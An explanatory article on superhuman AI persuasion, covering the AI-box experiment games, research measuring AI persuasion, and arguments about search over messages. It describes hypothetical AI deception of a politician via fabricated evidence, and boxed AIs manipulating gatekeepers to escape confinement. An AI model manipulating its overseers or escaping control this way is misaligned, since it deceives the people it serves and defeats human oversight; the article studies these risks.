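# Superhuman persuasion and mind hacking as an AI risk

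## What do superhuman persuasion and mind hacking mean?

Superhuman persuasion is an AI system's ability to change what people believe, want or choose more effectively than human persuaders can. This ability is partly measured and partly hypothetical. It concerns writers on AI risk because a program without a body, money or weapons could still affect the physical world by getting people to act on its behalf. "Mind hacking" is a looser name for the extreme case, in which messages control a person roughly as an exploit controls a computer, regardless of that person's own judgement. People argued about the idea on internet forums for years before any chatbot was good enough to test. More recently, researchers have run experiments on AI persuasion with tens of thousands of participants.

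The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician with an AI adviser that is usually right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime human aide is secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, other things seem to bear this out. The chief of staff remarks that the aide has hardly been at work. A think-tank paper with compelling graphs, fabricated by an AI, concludes that the aide's foreign-policy advice has been consistently misguided. The politician also receives constituent emails, some of them synthetic, demanding action on the issue the aide said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments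 available.

The author thinks many politicians would never check the lie, because it arrives among a great deal of true advice. The essay claims that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but probably could not convince them that 1+1=3. One commenter agreed that officials would be tempted to defer to systems this capable on every strategic question, but objected to calling this persuasion, arguing that deferring to a competent adviser is a different problem from falling for a skilled persuader. The author had already conceded that the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion, since its influence would come mostly from the trust it has earned and its control over what the politician reads, so a good part of the disagreement was about terminology.

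### Persuasion and its neighbours

Broadly, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices by communicating with them. Both a doctor's honest explanation and a swindler's story fit this definition, so researchers divide the category further. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates rational persuasion, which openly offers a person facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. It treats deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, as a form of manipulation. It puts coercion in a separate category because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. The study's scheme does not include trade, which differs from coercion in that it rewards agreement instead of penalizing refusal.

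All of these could occur in the politician's office. The forged think-tank paper is deception. The weak defence of the aide is manipulation, and a check for lies would miss it if it contains no false sentences, which is possible. Threatening to publish the politician's private messages would be coercion, and offering help with re-election in return for the aide's dismissal would be trade. The early warning about the infrastructure bill was an honest attempt at rational persuasion, and the harm caused by ignoring it later makes the lie believable.

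Authors do not draw these lines in the same places. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes: a persuader supplies information or arguments that the target takes into its reasoning, a deceiver introduces false premises, and a coercer threatens costs. By that scheme the forged paper is not persuasion at all, whereas Akbulut and colleagues would call it persuasion of a harmful kind. (Attempts to define manipulation formally disagree as well.)

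The definition matters because each kind of influence needs something different to work. Bribery requires money, and blackmail requires a secret. Deception requires some control over what the target can check, while argument requires only a channel and the target's attention. One person may say that no chatbot could ever talk them into betraying a colleague, while another says that an AI could get them to do it by finding out what they are hiding. These two may agree on every fact and differ only over whether blackmail counts as persuasion.

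The forum post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a playful attempt to test this. Its author, who writes the newsletter of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, opened a market that would settle "NO" unless users could persuade the author to settle it "YES" within about a month. Users threatened bad ratings and offered cat pictures, and one promised to cut off his toes. On the last night the author fully intended to settle NO. The next morning the author settled YES, moved by about $4,000 in pledges to charity and by the persistence of one user who had a side-bet with his son. One reader concluded that bribery and blackmail work best. The author's main lesson was that persuasion provokes resistance, because the harder one camp of traders pushed, the harder the other pushed back. The author also found that bribery worked far better alongside other kinds of appeal, and doubted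 that a successful bribe would show much about an AI. If someone gave an AI $10,000 to bribe people with, the money might be what persuaded them.

A bribe depends on the payment, which would tempt the target no matter who offered it, and on convincing the target that the payment will come. An AI could be better or worse than a person at convincing them. A test that gives the AI a large budget therefore mostly measures the effect of the money, but a test with no money misses the risk that an AI could bribe people with money it earned or stole.

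### Three claims under one name

Even when people agree on what counts as persuasion, "AI will be superhumanly persuasive" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about the topic switch between these meanings.

The weak claim is that AI systems persuade people more than the best human persuaders do in the same setting, so outperforming ordinary people is not enough. The creator of the Manifold market criticized an earlier announcement of superhuman persuasion, saying that beating bored undergraduates in a chat window is like beating random people at chess. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found the AI systems more persuasive. This is good evidence for the weak claim in text conversations between strangers.

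The middle claim is that an AI with access, trust and time could get important people to make grave decisions they would otherwise reject. The politician's case belongs at this level. In a common version of this claim, summed up by the title of another essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an AI in the right position would need only a modest edge in persuasion. The essay says existing political systems would probably not withstand superintelligence, even without faster routes to power such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

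The strong claim is that a sufficiently capable AI could bring almost anyone to almost any belief or act through conversation alone. This is what "mind hacking" usually means. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* ranks the possibilities from a mediocre salesman, through an ordinary persuasive person and a charismatic leader like Rasputin, to something hypnotic, and finally to arbitrary control, where the AI emits a noise like a dial-up modem and your arm moves an inch to the left. The weak claim requires only the middle levels, at least for short conversations about policy, while the strong claim requires levels near the top. *levels of superpersuasion* says that anything above a charismatic leader who can address a great many people at once and fit the message to each would be surprising.

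Experiments showing that AI can shift opinions don't establish that it can sway high-stakes decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues studied online survey participants who had chosen to take part, and the typical conversation about a UK policy lasted 14 minutes. The participants had little to lose by changing their minds. A politician deciding whether to dismiss an aide of many years has a stake in the answer, other people to ask, and perhaps a firm prior view. That doesn't necessarily make the politician harder to persuade. The same paper notes that its persuaders were strangers to the participants, while messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and a long-standing AI adviser has such a relationship. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate AI's ability to persuade someone in the politician's position.

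The middle claim could be true even if the weak one is false. An AI with ordinary powers of argument might still steer a government if officials had learned to rely on its judgement and got most of their information from its summaries. A 14-minute chat with a stranger would not reveal this kind of influence. The step from the middle claim to the strong one is different and larger, since people do sometimes come to believe that a loyal colleague has betrayed them, and a month of corroborating evidence is much more than conversation alone.

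If the strong claim were true, the middle one would follow, because whatever an AI could do by talk alone it could also do with access and trust. But refuting the strong claim doesn't refute the others. For example, showing that no ten words could make a person kill themselves wouldn't settle whether the aide keeps the job.

### A persuasive tool and a persuader with its own aims

The politician's scenario doesn't specify who wanted the aide gone, but it leaves open two possibilities. The AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and the aide might stand in its way. Or a foreign state might have tampered with the AI's training to give it a secret loyalty, in which case people would be behind the lie. The politician would see the same emails and graphs in either case.

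The remedies differ, however. When a campaign or a gang of fraudsters uses a persuasive AI, the developer can refuse the request or close the account, and the law has somebody to prosecute. Those measures do little against a misaligned AI, because the developer may not know that anything is wrong. The people such a system would have most reason to influence also include the ones in charge of checking it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors of AI systems as possible targets, alongside the more familiar worries about lobbyists and scams. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasive AI carries risks somewhat distinct from those of a power-seeking system. It suggests that the larger dangers may arise after developers have solved alignment in some narrow sense, if people are still not wise enough to handle the technology.

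AI persuasion can also be unintentional. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts any case in which a system changes what its users believe, whether or not anyone meant it to. Its example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient. Google did not want to convince him of that, and put him on leave. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) raises the possibility that a system could learn to manipulate people during training without its designers intending it, and says nobody can rule this out without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it.

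Most experiments bear on misuse, because researchers tell the AI what to argue for and observe how well it does. Akbulut and colleagues partly tested whether an AI would manipulate people on its own initiative. In one condition they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another they gave it a hidden goal, told it not to deceive, and counted how often it used manipulative techniques anyway. But the researchers still chose the goal. Persuasion scores don't measure whether an AI would adopt such a goal unprompted, which depends on its motives.

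### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Nearly all the experimental evidence on AI persuasion comes from one procedure. Participants read a statement, often about public policy, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

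An example with invented numbers shows why the control group matters. Two hundred people, split into two groups of 100, rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its old bridge to cars". Both groups start at an average of 50. One group then talks to an AI system that argues for closing the bridge, while the other chats with the same system about cooking. Afterwards the bridge group averages 61 and the cooking group 53, so the persuasive effect is 61 − 53 = 8 points. The bridge group's 11-point rise overstates the effect, because the cooking group also rose by 3 points, perhaps just from thinking about the question a second time.

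The starting rating corrects for chance differences between the groups. If the bridge group had started at 52 and ended at 61, it would have gained 9 points against the cooking group's 3, and a fairer estimate of the effect would be 6 points. Random assignment makes groups similar but seldom identical. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which divided 1,500 people into three groups, the average starting ratings were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3.

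Individual ratings in that experiment had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of roughly 25 points. With the same spread and 100 people in each group, a comparison using only the average final ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × 25 × √(2/100), or 7 points, so the invented effect of 8 pp could plausibly be anything from 1 to 15 pp. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, which is why the serious studies are so large. Adjusting for starting ratings narrows it further.

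The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants had a short chat with the AI about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, so just talking to one might have shifted participants' views. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards slanted towards one option. Their study therefore measured how much more effect the AI had than one-sided reading, and its result isn't directly comparable with an effect measured against small talk.

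An average also doesn't show how much each person shifted. In the invented example, all 100 people may have shifted by 8 points, or ten may have shifted by 80 while the rest didn't shift at all. The difference might not matter to a campaign trying to reach a million voters. But the adviser in the politician's office has to convince one particular person, and the average effect on strangers is a poor guide to how that person will respond.

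Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from the psychology of persuasion between an opinion, the answer someone gives when asked, and an attitude, the inclination to approach or avoid something, which they think is closer to what people actually do. A 0 to 100 scale records only the answer, so some experiments add a choice involving money, or contact participants again months later to see whether the change has lasted. The Manifold market's creator considers such ratings irrelevant to most fears about AI persuasion, where the test is whether someone can be brought to do something they have firmly decided against. Researchers can test this only to a limited extent, because they may not talk participants into real harm. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for small commitments, some of them financial, and afterwards gave everyone a debriefing with a compulsory quiz.

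## How did the warning begin?

The worry is older than any AI system that researchers could have tested. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set it out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an article for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge expected machines to become more intelligent than people within about thirty years. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed that such machines were coming, but thought people could hold them to rules or confine them physically, inspect what they produced, and use it safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

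Vinge argued by analogy with a prisoner confined to a house, with only a thin data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds outside, so a master who spends one minute reading a message and typing a reply gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare the next one. Vinge called such a mind, human in kind but much faster, weakly superhuman. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ in quality as well, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thought would add up to any human insight.

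The prisoner escapes by giving advice that the masters want and sometimes act on without foreseeing all the consequences. This differs from talking a guard into opening the door, although people who warn about confined AI often mention the two together. Vinge also rejected the other half of Drexler's proposal, which was to restrict the machine with rules. He argued that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it plainly less able, and that competition would favour unrestricted machines.

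Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, saw the person guarding an AI as the weak point. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined guarding an AI four times as smart as himself on an isolated computer that could only print text to a terminal. He thought it "might be a fair fight" if he started out determined to keep the AI in and watched for signs that it was changing his mind. But if he kept talking to it instead of taking a sledgehammer to the machine, he thought he would eventually lose. The AI would have to change his mind in steps too small for him to notice, so that he lost the will to destroy it before he realized what was happening. He gave himself no chance against anything much smarter.

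The post wasn't a warning, because Yudkowsky added that in real life he would let the AI out immediately as its friend, and that this was the right thing to do. By 2002 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was using the same prediction to argue that nobody should rely on a box.

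### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky's web page on the AI-box experiment opens with a dialogue between two unnamed people. The first proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The second answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but that a "transhuman" one would talk its way out however good the hardware was, because "Humans are not secure". The first replies that they could always say no, and can't imagine any words that would change that. The second then offers to pay the first $10 if a two-hour conversation doesn't persuade them to let the AI out.

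When a member of the mailing list asked what this could prove, Yudkowsky explained that people kept telling him they would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them of its good intentions. He would answer that it could "hack into the surrounding humans mentally", and they would say that they couldn't imagine how. He wanted to show that they were too confident in their ability to resist. The stronger claim, that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, is an inference from this. If a clever person can overcome someone's resistance in two hours, a much cleverer machine presumably can too.

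One player plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out of its box. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper is free to decide firmly beforehand to refuse. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after those two games. Before playing, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he kept to the AI player's restrictions anyway and wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's.

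The person playing the AI may not offer or threaten anything real. The AI may promise the gatekeeper's character anything, but its player may not promise the other player $100 or hire thugs. The gatekeeper has to free the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the release phrase in answer to another question doesn't count. Accepting a blueprint for a nanotechnology device or granting limited internet access doesn't count either, even where a real AI could obviously use these to escape. This restriction rules out escape through Vinge's "helpful advice", so the AI wins only if the gatekeeper decides to release it.

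Within those limits, the AI player may lie and manipulate freely, and decides what is true in the fictional world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player describes the code. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can write that the week has passed.

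The gatekeeper must keep talking until time runs out, and can't arrange to destroy the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release it, and may not consult friends during the game or insist on a committee. Otherwise, they can use bad logic, drop out of character, or refuse for two hours without giving a reason. They have the last word in any dispute about the rules. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

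Yudkowsky suggested variants that he had no time to play. In one the AI must win over a committee, and in another an outside judge decides whether the AI has slipped the gatekeeper a dangerous gift. Much later he described a version in which the AI player can send only one message.

### Wins and losses

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, and announced the games in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a post to the same list. Both gatekeepers let him out. McFadzean already knew that Russell had given in, but still said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to make him do the same.

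Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

Yudkowsky therefore won three of the five games. In the later games the gatekeepers would have had to pay far more if they gave in, which might explain the losses. He also thought that these players were merely curious and didn't sincerely believe that a transhuman AI would fail. Five games are too few to tell whether the money, the players or luck made the difference. He has said of his method only that he used no bribe or clever trick and "did it the hard way". On his page about the experiment, he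 calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none.

Other people have since played the game. The AI Alignment Forum's page on boxing lists 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. It reports that he and Yudkowsky were both let out in many of their games, but not all.

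In January 2013, a player called Tuxedage lost an AI Box game as the AI, but concluded that winning must be much easier than most people assume. Tuxedage then reported one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The win as the AI was against SoundLogic, who had wanted to play partly out of curiosity about arguments they couldn't imagine. Asked later, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision, and said they had been willing to release the AI for quite a while before the feeling passed. A change of mind that wears off is a weak result for most kinds of persuasion, but it matters here because releasing a dangerous AI might be impossible to undo.

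In late September 2013 Tuxedage reported two more games, both losses. By then Tuxedage had called wins for the AI the exception, and had claimed that in the many games played, only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had won as the AI. Corwin's games contradict that claim, which suggests that nobody was keeping a full count.

Most of what outsiders know about how a gatekeeper gives in comes from a game that the players chose to publish. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) released the logs with the gatekeeper's consent, though the two had to reconstruct one stretch from memory. Beforehand, the gatekeeper gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of winning. He gave a real question-answering AI a 25% chance against himself and an 80% chance against the average person. pinkgothic didn't expect to win either, and reported no particular skill at argument but a long-standing hobby of text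 role-playing.

The AI character was friendly and wanted to help mankind and to be free. The gatekeeper had agreed to play the head of a project whose staff trusted his judgement completely, in a scenario where the AI's friendliness was unknown. He set the pace for most of the session, which in pinkgothic's account worked against him because he became so invested in his part that he found it hard to step outside it. pinkgothic also knew him as a compassionate man. These details make the result believable, but they also show how much it depended on these two players and on a scenario that gave the gatekeeper no particular reason to think the AI was hostile.

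In a game from around 2024, a forum user called Datawitch agreed to be the gatekeeper after telling a housemate, Ra, that losing was impossible. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how Datawitch typed the release phrase after about four exhausting hours. The players bet no money and didn't announce the game publicly beforehand. Datawitch was more convinced afterward that they would have no chance against a real superintelligence, but said winning wouldn't have shown much about how they would do against one.

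### What the games can establish

Yudkowsky explained the secrecy in July 2002, when a list member asked to see the conversations. He said that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for that, and so convince themselves that nothing else would work on them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer). One reader of pinkgothic's logs did say that, if worried that the AI might be unfriendly, they would never have done what this gatekeeper did. But the same reader found the game convincing, and concluded that a boxed AI would only need people to accept that it was sentient, because then somebody would free it.

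Privacy is another, more ordinary reason for secrecy. One of the two players in the Datawitch game wrote that they had said things they wouldn't want on a public forum, and that the conversation would have gone differently if they hadn't expected it to stay private.

Because the chats are private, outsiders have to take the players' word for what happened. A forum critic argued in *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. The critic said that a person can threaten another person's family, which a boxed AI can't do. Others replied that the rules forbid real threats, and the critic answered that nobody can confirm the players followed the rules without seeing the chat. Commenters on Datawitch's post suggested that some gatekeepers give in, or pretend to, because they want the public to take AI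 risk seriously.

Yudkowsky faced an early form of this objection in 2002, when Michael Wiik asked what would happen if the AI player lied about keeping the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper interprets the rules and announces the result, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent "shows something in itself". But agreeing to help fake a result doesn't show that a gatekeeper would be willing to free a real AI.

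A trusted third party could read the log and answer a few questions in public, such as whether any bribe took place. For Tuxedage's winning game, someone read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Hal Finney (2002), a member of the original mailing list, proposed questioning the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could judge how firmly that person meant to refuse. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it the next time he set up the experiment.

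The choice of players is another problem. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. Beating them is more impressive than beating somebody indifferent, but the policy also limited his opponents to people who already took superintelligence seriously. One commenter wondered whether readers of LessWrong, the forum where most of the later players met, let the AI out because they are unusually ready to take arguments seriously. The published record is also selective. A gatekeeper wrote that they had never reported their win because the result seemed predictable, and asked how many others had done the same.

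A sceptical commenter on Datawitch's post offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000, or up to ten times those sums, that they could keep any human player in the box. Anyone with better than a 1-in-11 chance of winning would profit on average by accepting. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept, and thought that gatekeepers who lose don't care enough about the outcome.

The rule against leaving or consulting anyone is harder to judge. Without it, a gatekeeper could close the window and the game would test nothing. But a real guard can go home, sleep on a decision and ask a colleague, and an organization can require several people to agree before acting. The games are therefore evidence only about a lone guard who has to keep listening. Datawitch pointed out that the game is easier for the gatekeeper than the real job in other ways, since two hours of chat is much less than eight hours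 a day with a superhuman system. But the game also makes release easier, because everyone who has typed the release phrase knew that there was no AI and that nothing would happen. These differences have opposite effects, and nobody knows how large they are.

Another commenter compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards constantly but very rarely talk their way out. The comparison is fair evidence of how well ordinary people can persuade guards who have something to lose. It is weaker evidence about an AI, because prisoners are on average no cleverer than guards.

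A genuine win for the AI player is good evidence that people can be talked into things they can't imagine being talked into. The gatekeeper who gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of winning lost. A win is much weaker evidence that an AI could do the same to almost anyone with real consequences at stake. Gatekeeper wins don't refute that claim, because the AI player was only human, but anyone who becomes more worried when the AI player wins should become slightly less worried when the AI player loses. Yudkowsky's two losses as the AI player came when the gatekeepers had the most money to lose.

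Colin Hales disputed the premise from the start, writing in 2002 that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never be in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose larger boxes, such as a sealed lab. Two decades later, Datawitch observed in a post that OpenAI and Google had connected their AIs to the internet within months of launching them. One reader of the post argued that the gatekeeper's job still exists, because staff at AI companies read what a new model writes and decide whether to approve it for release. The reader added that many of these staff probably consider themselves immune to persuasion.

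### From the forums into print

Two papers brought the problem into academic journals in 2012. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) summarizes the ways they thought an oracle might get free even if the hardware were perfect. It might manipulate its controllers socially, pretend to be benevolent, blackmail or bribe them, or give answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to its release. The list includes both Yudkowsky's route and Vinge's. It also includes hidden effects and bribes of real value, which the AI-box experiment rules out.

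The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published the other paper, *Leakproofing the Singularity*. It responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a "leakproof" way of building superhuman AI, inside an environment that no information leaves. Yampolskiy treated this as a computer security problem and proposed a confinement protocol that he hoped would delay harm while people benefited from the system. Limiting what a confined AI can say to its keepers makes it less able to persuade them, but also less useful. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also describes confinement as controlling the information that crosses the boundary as well as the hardware. It lists the human overseers among the weaknesses, since an AI could use social engineering to trick them into granting access.

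Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger audience. Bostrom listed six abilities that would make an AI especially powerful if it far exceeded people in them, including hacking, strategic planning and "social manipulation". Social manipulation would let a boxed AI persuade its gatekeepers to release it. It would also let an AI recruit human supporters and influence what states and organizations do. An AI that can sway a government might not need anyone to release it, which is close to the middle claim, in which an AI with access and trust gets important people to make grave decisions. Bostrom reached this idea by reasoning about what a much greater intelligence could do, since no AI system in 2014 was persuasive enough to measure.

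Later authors mostly took the point as given. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists persuading or tricking gatekeepers as one way an AI could escape containment, and pretending to malfunction so that people lower the defences as another. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) states that we are all vulnerable to an oracle's social engineering. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that it may be infeasible to keep a highly intelligent system in its box, though boxing may still help with more limited ones. For the claim about highly intelligent systems, it cites Yudkowsky's 2002 account of the AI-box experiment and a 2016 paper that argues from the theory of computation.

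Such citations gave the games some authority but did not make them better evidence. A footnote in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* says that the player in the AI's role won surprisingly often in informal experiments, whereas Tuxedage considered such wins exceptional. The paper's argument doesn't depend on the footnote. It assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and that the oracle aims to find that answer. It then looks for designs that would still be safe.

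## Why might human minds be vulnerable?

The assumption that some answer would get an oracle released is a special case of the broader assumption that the best human persuaders fall well short of what persuasion could do. The strong claim requires this gap to be very large. The middle claim requires a smaller gap, because trust and access account for part of the AI's influence. Nobody has measured the gap directly, so people argue for it from general facts about minds and messages, and from experiments in which programs exploit quirks of human choice and perception.

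### Arguments for headroom

People who can't think of a message that would persuade them have learned little about whether a cleverer mind could find one. The people Yudkowsky challenged to the AI-box game said they couldn't imagine how an AI could persuade them, but a beginner at chess also can't imagine the moves a grandmaster will use to win.

The chess player, however, knows that winning moves exist, because strong players beat beginners every day. Nobody knows in the same way whether any message would move a firmly decided person. Persuasion might be more like noughts and crosses, where anyone who has learned the right replies can hold any opponent to a draw, however intelligent. Sceptics lean towards this view because listeners are unpredictable, circumstances matter a great deal, and people push back when they notice pressure. Some people are far more charismatic than others, which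 shows that the average persuader is well below the limit of what is possible, but not that the best one is. The argument from imagination therefore shows that we can't rule out such a message just because we can't think of one, but it gives little reason to believe that one exists.

A second argument is that an AI could know its listener well. A canvasser at the door knows almost nothing about the person who opens it, while an AI adviser might have read years of that person's correspondence and seen which arguments changed their mind before. But those records show how the person behaves in ordinary conditions, while the strong claim is about messages unlike any the person has met. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to steer people's choices and discussed the problem that a model fitted to normal behaviour may predict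 badly once the program pushes people into situations the data don't cover. Detailed data would probably help an AI most with requests that resemble ones the person has granted before.

People's preferences are also inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader who finds them holding tea can sell them cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, leaving them with the drink they started with and three pennies poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Few people are this inconsistent about drinks, but many answer the same question differently when its wording or order changes. An AI that had mapped these inconsistencies could get a particular answer by choosing the wording and order, possibly without saying anything false.

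Real people's preferences aren't fixed, though, and most people would stop trading after a round or two. Being inconsistent in one area also doesn't mean that a person can be led to any choice. A gatekeeper might contradict themselves about which risks are worth taking and still refuse to release the AI, however the request is worded. The argument from inconsistency is strongest when the person finds the options about equally good.

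### What a search over messages buys

An AI can also draft far more messages than any human persuader and send only the best. How much this helps depends on how widely messages differ in their effects. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 random messages will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The table gives a hypothetical example where the average message moves people by 5 percentage points and the standard deviation between messages is 1 percentage point.

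| Messages searched | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Effect in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8.2 pp |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 9.9 pp |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 11.1 pp |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of messages searched improves the best one by less than the increase before. The expected best of n messages is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, a limit that grows extremely slowly. Doubling the advantage gained by searching 1,000 messages would require searching more than ten billion.

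The result would be different if the distribution had a fat tail, meaning that extreme effects are much more common than a bell curve allows. Book sales have a fat tail, since a few titles sell thousands of times as many copies as a typical one. If the share of messages with an effect larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, searching a thousand times as many messages makes the best one about ten times as strong. On a 0 to 100 scale this growth has to stop, because nobody can move past 100, but an AI could find much stronger messages before reaching that limit. An experiment with a few hundred messages is too small to show the shape of the far tail.

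The table also assumes that the AI can recognize the best message. In the earlier measurement example, narrowing the margin of error to about 1 point took 5,000 people per group, so testing a million messages that way would take five billion people. An AI would instead have to predict each message's effect, and its predictions would be imperfect. If they have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, the message that looks best out of a million will on average be only about 1.5 standard deviations (0.3 × 4.9) above the mean. A persuader who knew the true effects could do as well by choosing the best of ten messages.

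An AI may gain much more from searching for persuasive replies in a conversation than in a single message, because it can search again before every reply. Suppose it makes ten replies, picks the best of 1,000 drafts each time, and predicts perfectly how well each draft will work. Suppose also that the replies' effects are independent and add up. Each reply is then about 3.2 standard deviations better than an average one, for a total gain of 32. The sum of ten random replies varies only √10, or about 3.2, times as much as a single reply, because good and bad ones partly cancel. The whole conversation is therefore about 10 standard deviations better than an average one, after the AI has scored only 10,000 drafts. The AI would have to compare about 10²⁴ complete conversations to find one equally good.

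These assumptions are generous. A listener who has conceded the easy points will probably resist the rest, and one who notices a pattern may stop cooperating. Still, the calculation suggests that any risk from search comes less from one perfect message than from long conversations in which the AI gets accurate feedback.

### Can one short message be enough?

Some versions of the strong claim involve very short messages, even a single line of text. Even at that length, the number of possible messages is too large to be the limiting factor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per character once a reader takes context into account. At that rate, a 280-character text carries about 280 bits, so there are about 2²⁸⁰, or 10⁸⁴, sensible texts of that length. Astronomers usually estimate that the observable universe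 contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Even among so many candidates, there may be no irresistible text. If their effects followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the best of all 10⁸⁴ would be only about 19.5 standard deviations above average. In the invented example, that is a shift of about 25 percentage points, which is very large for a short text but far short of controlling the reader. If the distribution had a fat tail, the best text could have a much larger effect. The limit depends on how the reader responds, which can't be inferred from the number of texts.

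A short text works mostly through what the reader already knows, fears and wants. A shout of "Fire!" empties a theatre because the audience already knows that fire is dangerous. A 280-character message has little room for evidence and no room to earn trust over time. Presumably no intelligence could change a settled mind with a single character, while a year of conversation would give a clever persuader many opportunities. Nobody knows how much communication it takes before a sender's extra intelligence starts to matter.

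The forum thread *AI box* quotes Yudkowsky's rules for a one-message version of the AI-box game. The AI player prepares one sentence and sends it the moment the game starts. The gatekeeper wins as soon as they type a short phrase that destroys the AI, and they have told their friends beforehand that they will do this immediately. An old chat system limits the message to around 500 characters, which by Shannon's estimate still allows about 10¹⁵⁰ sentences. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but thought he would have a decent chance, if the stakes were large enough, against somebody who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

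The sentence only has to make the gatekeeper hesitate, not persuade them to free the AI. A gatekeeper who wants to hear more is back in something like the original game, with time for a real conversation. Curiosity would be an obvious weakness, especially when only a few dollars are at stake and the gatekeeper would like to see what a clever opponent might write. On the other hand, a gatekeeper who had told their friends about the game would look foolish if they waited.

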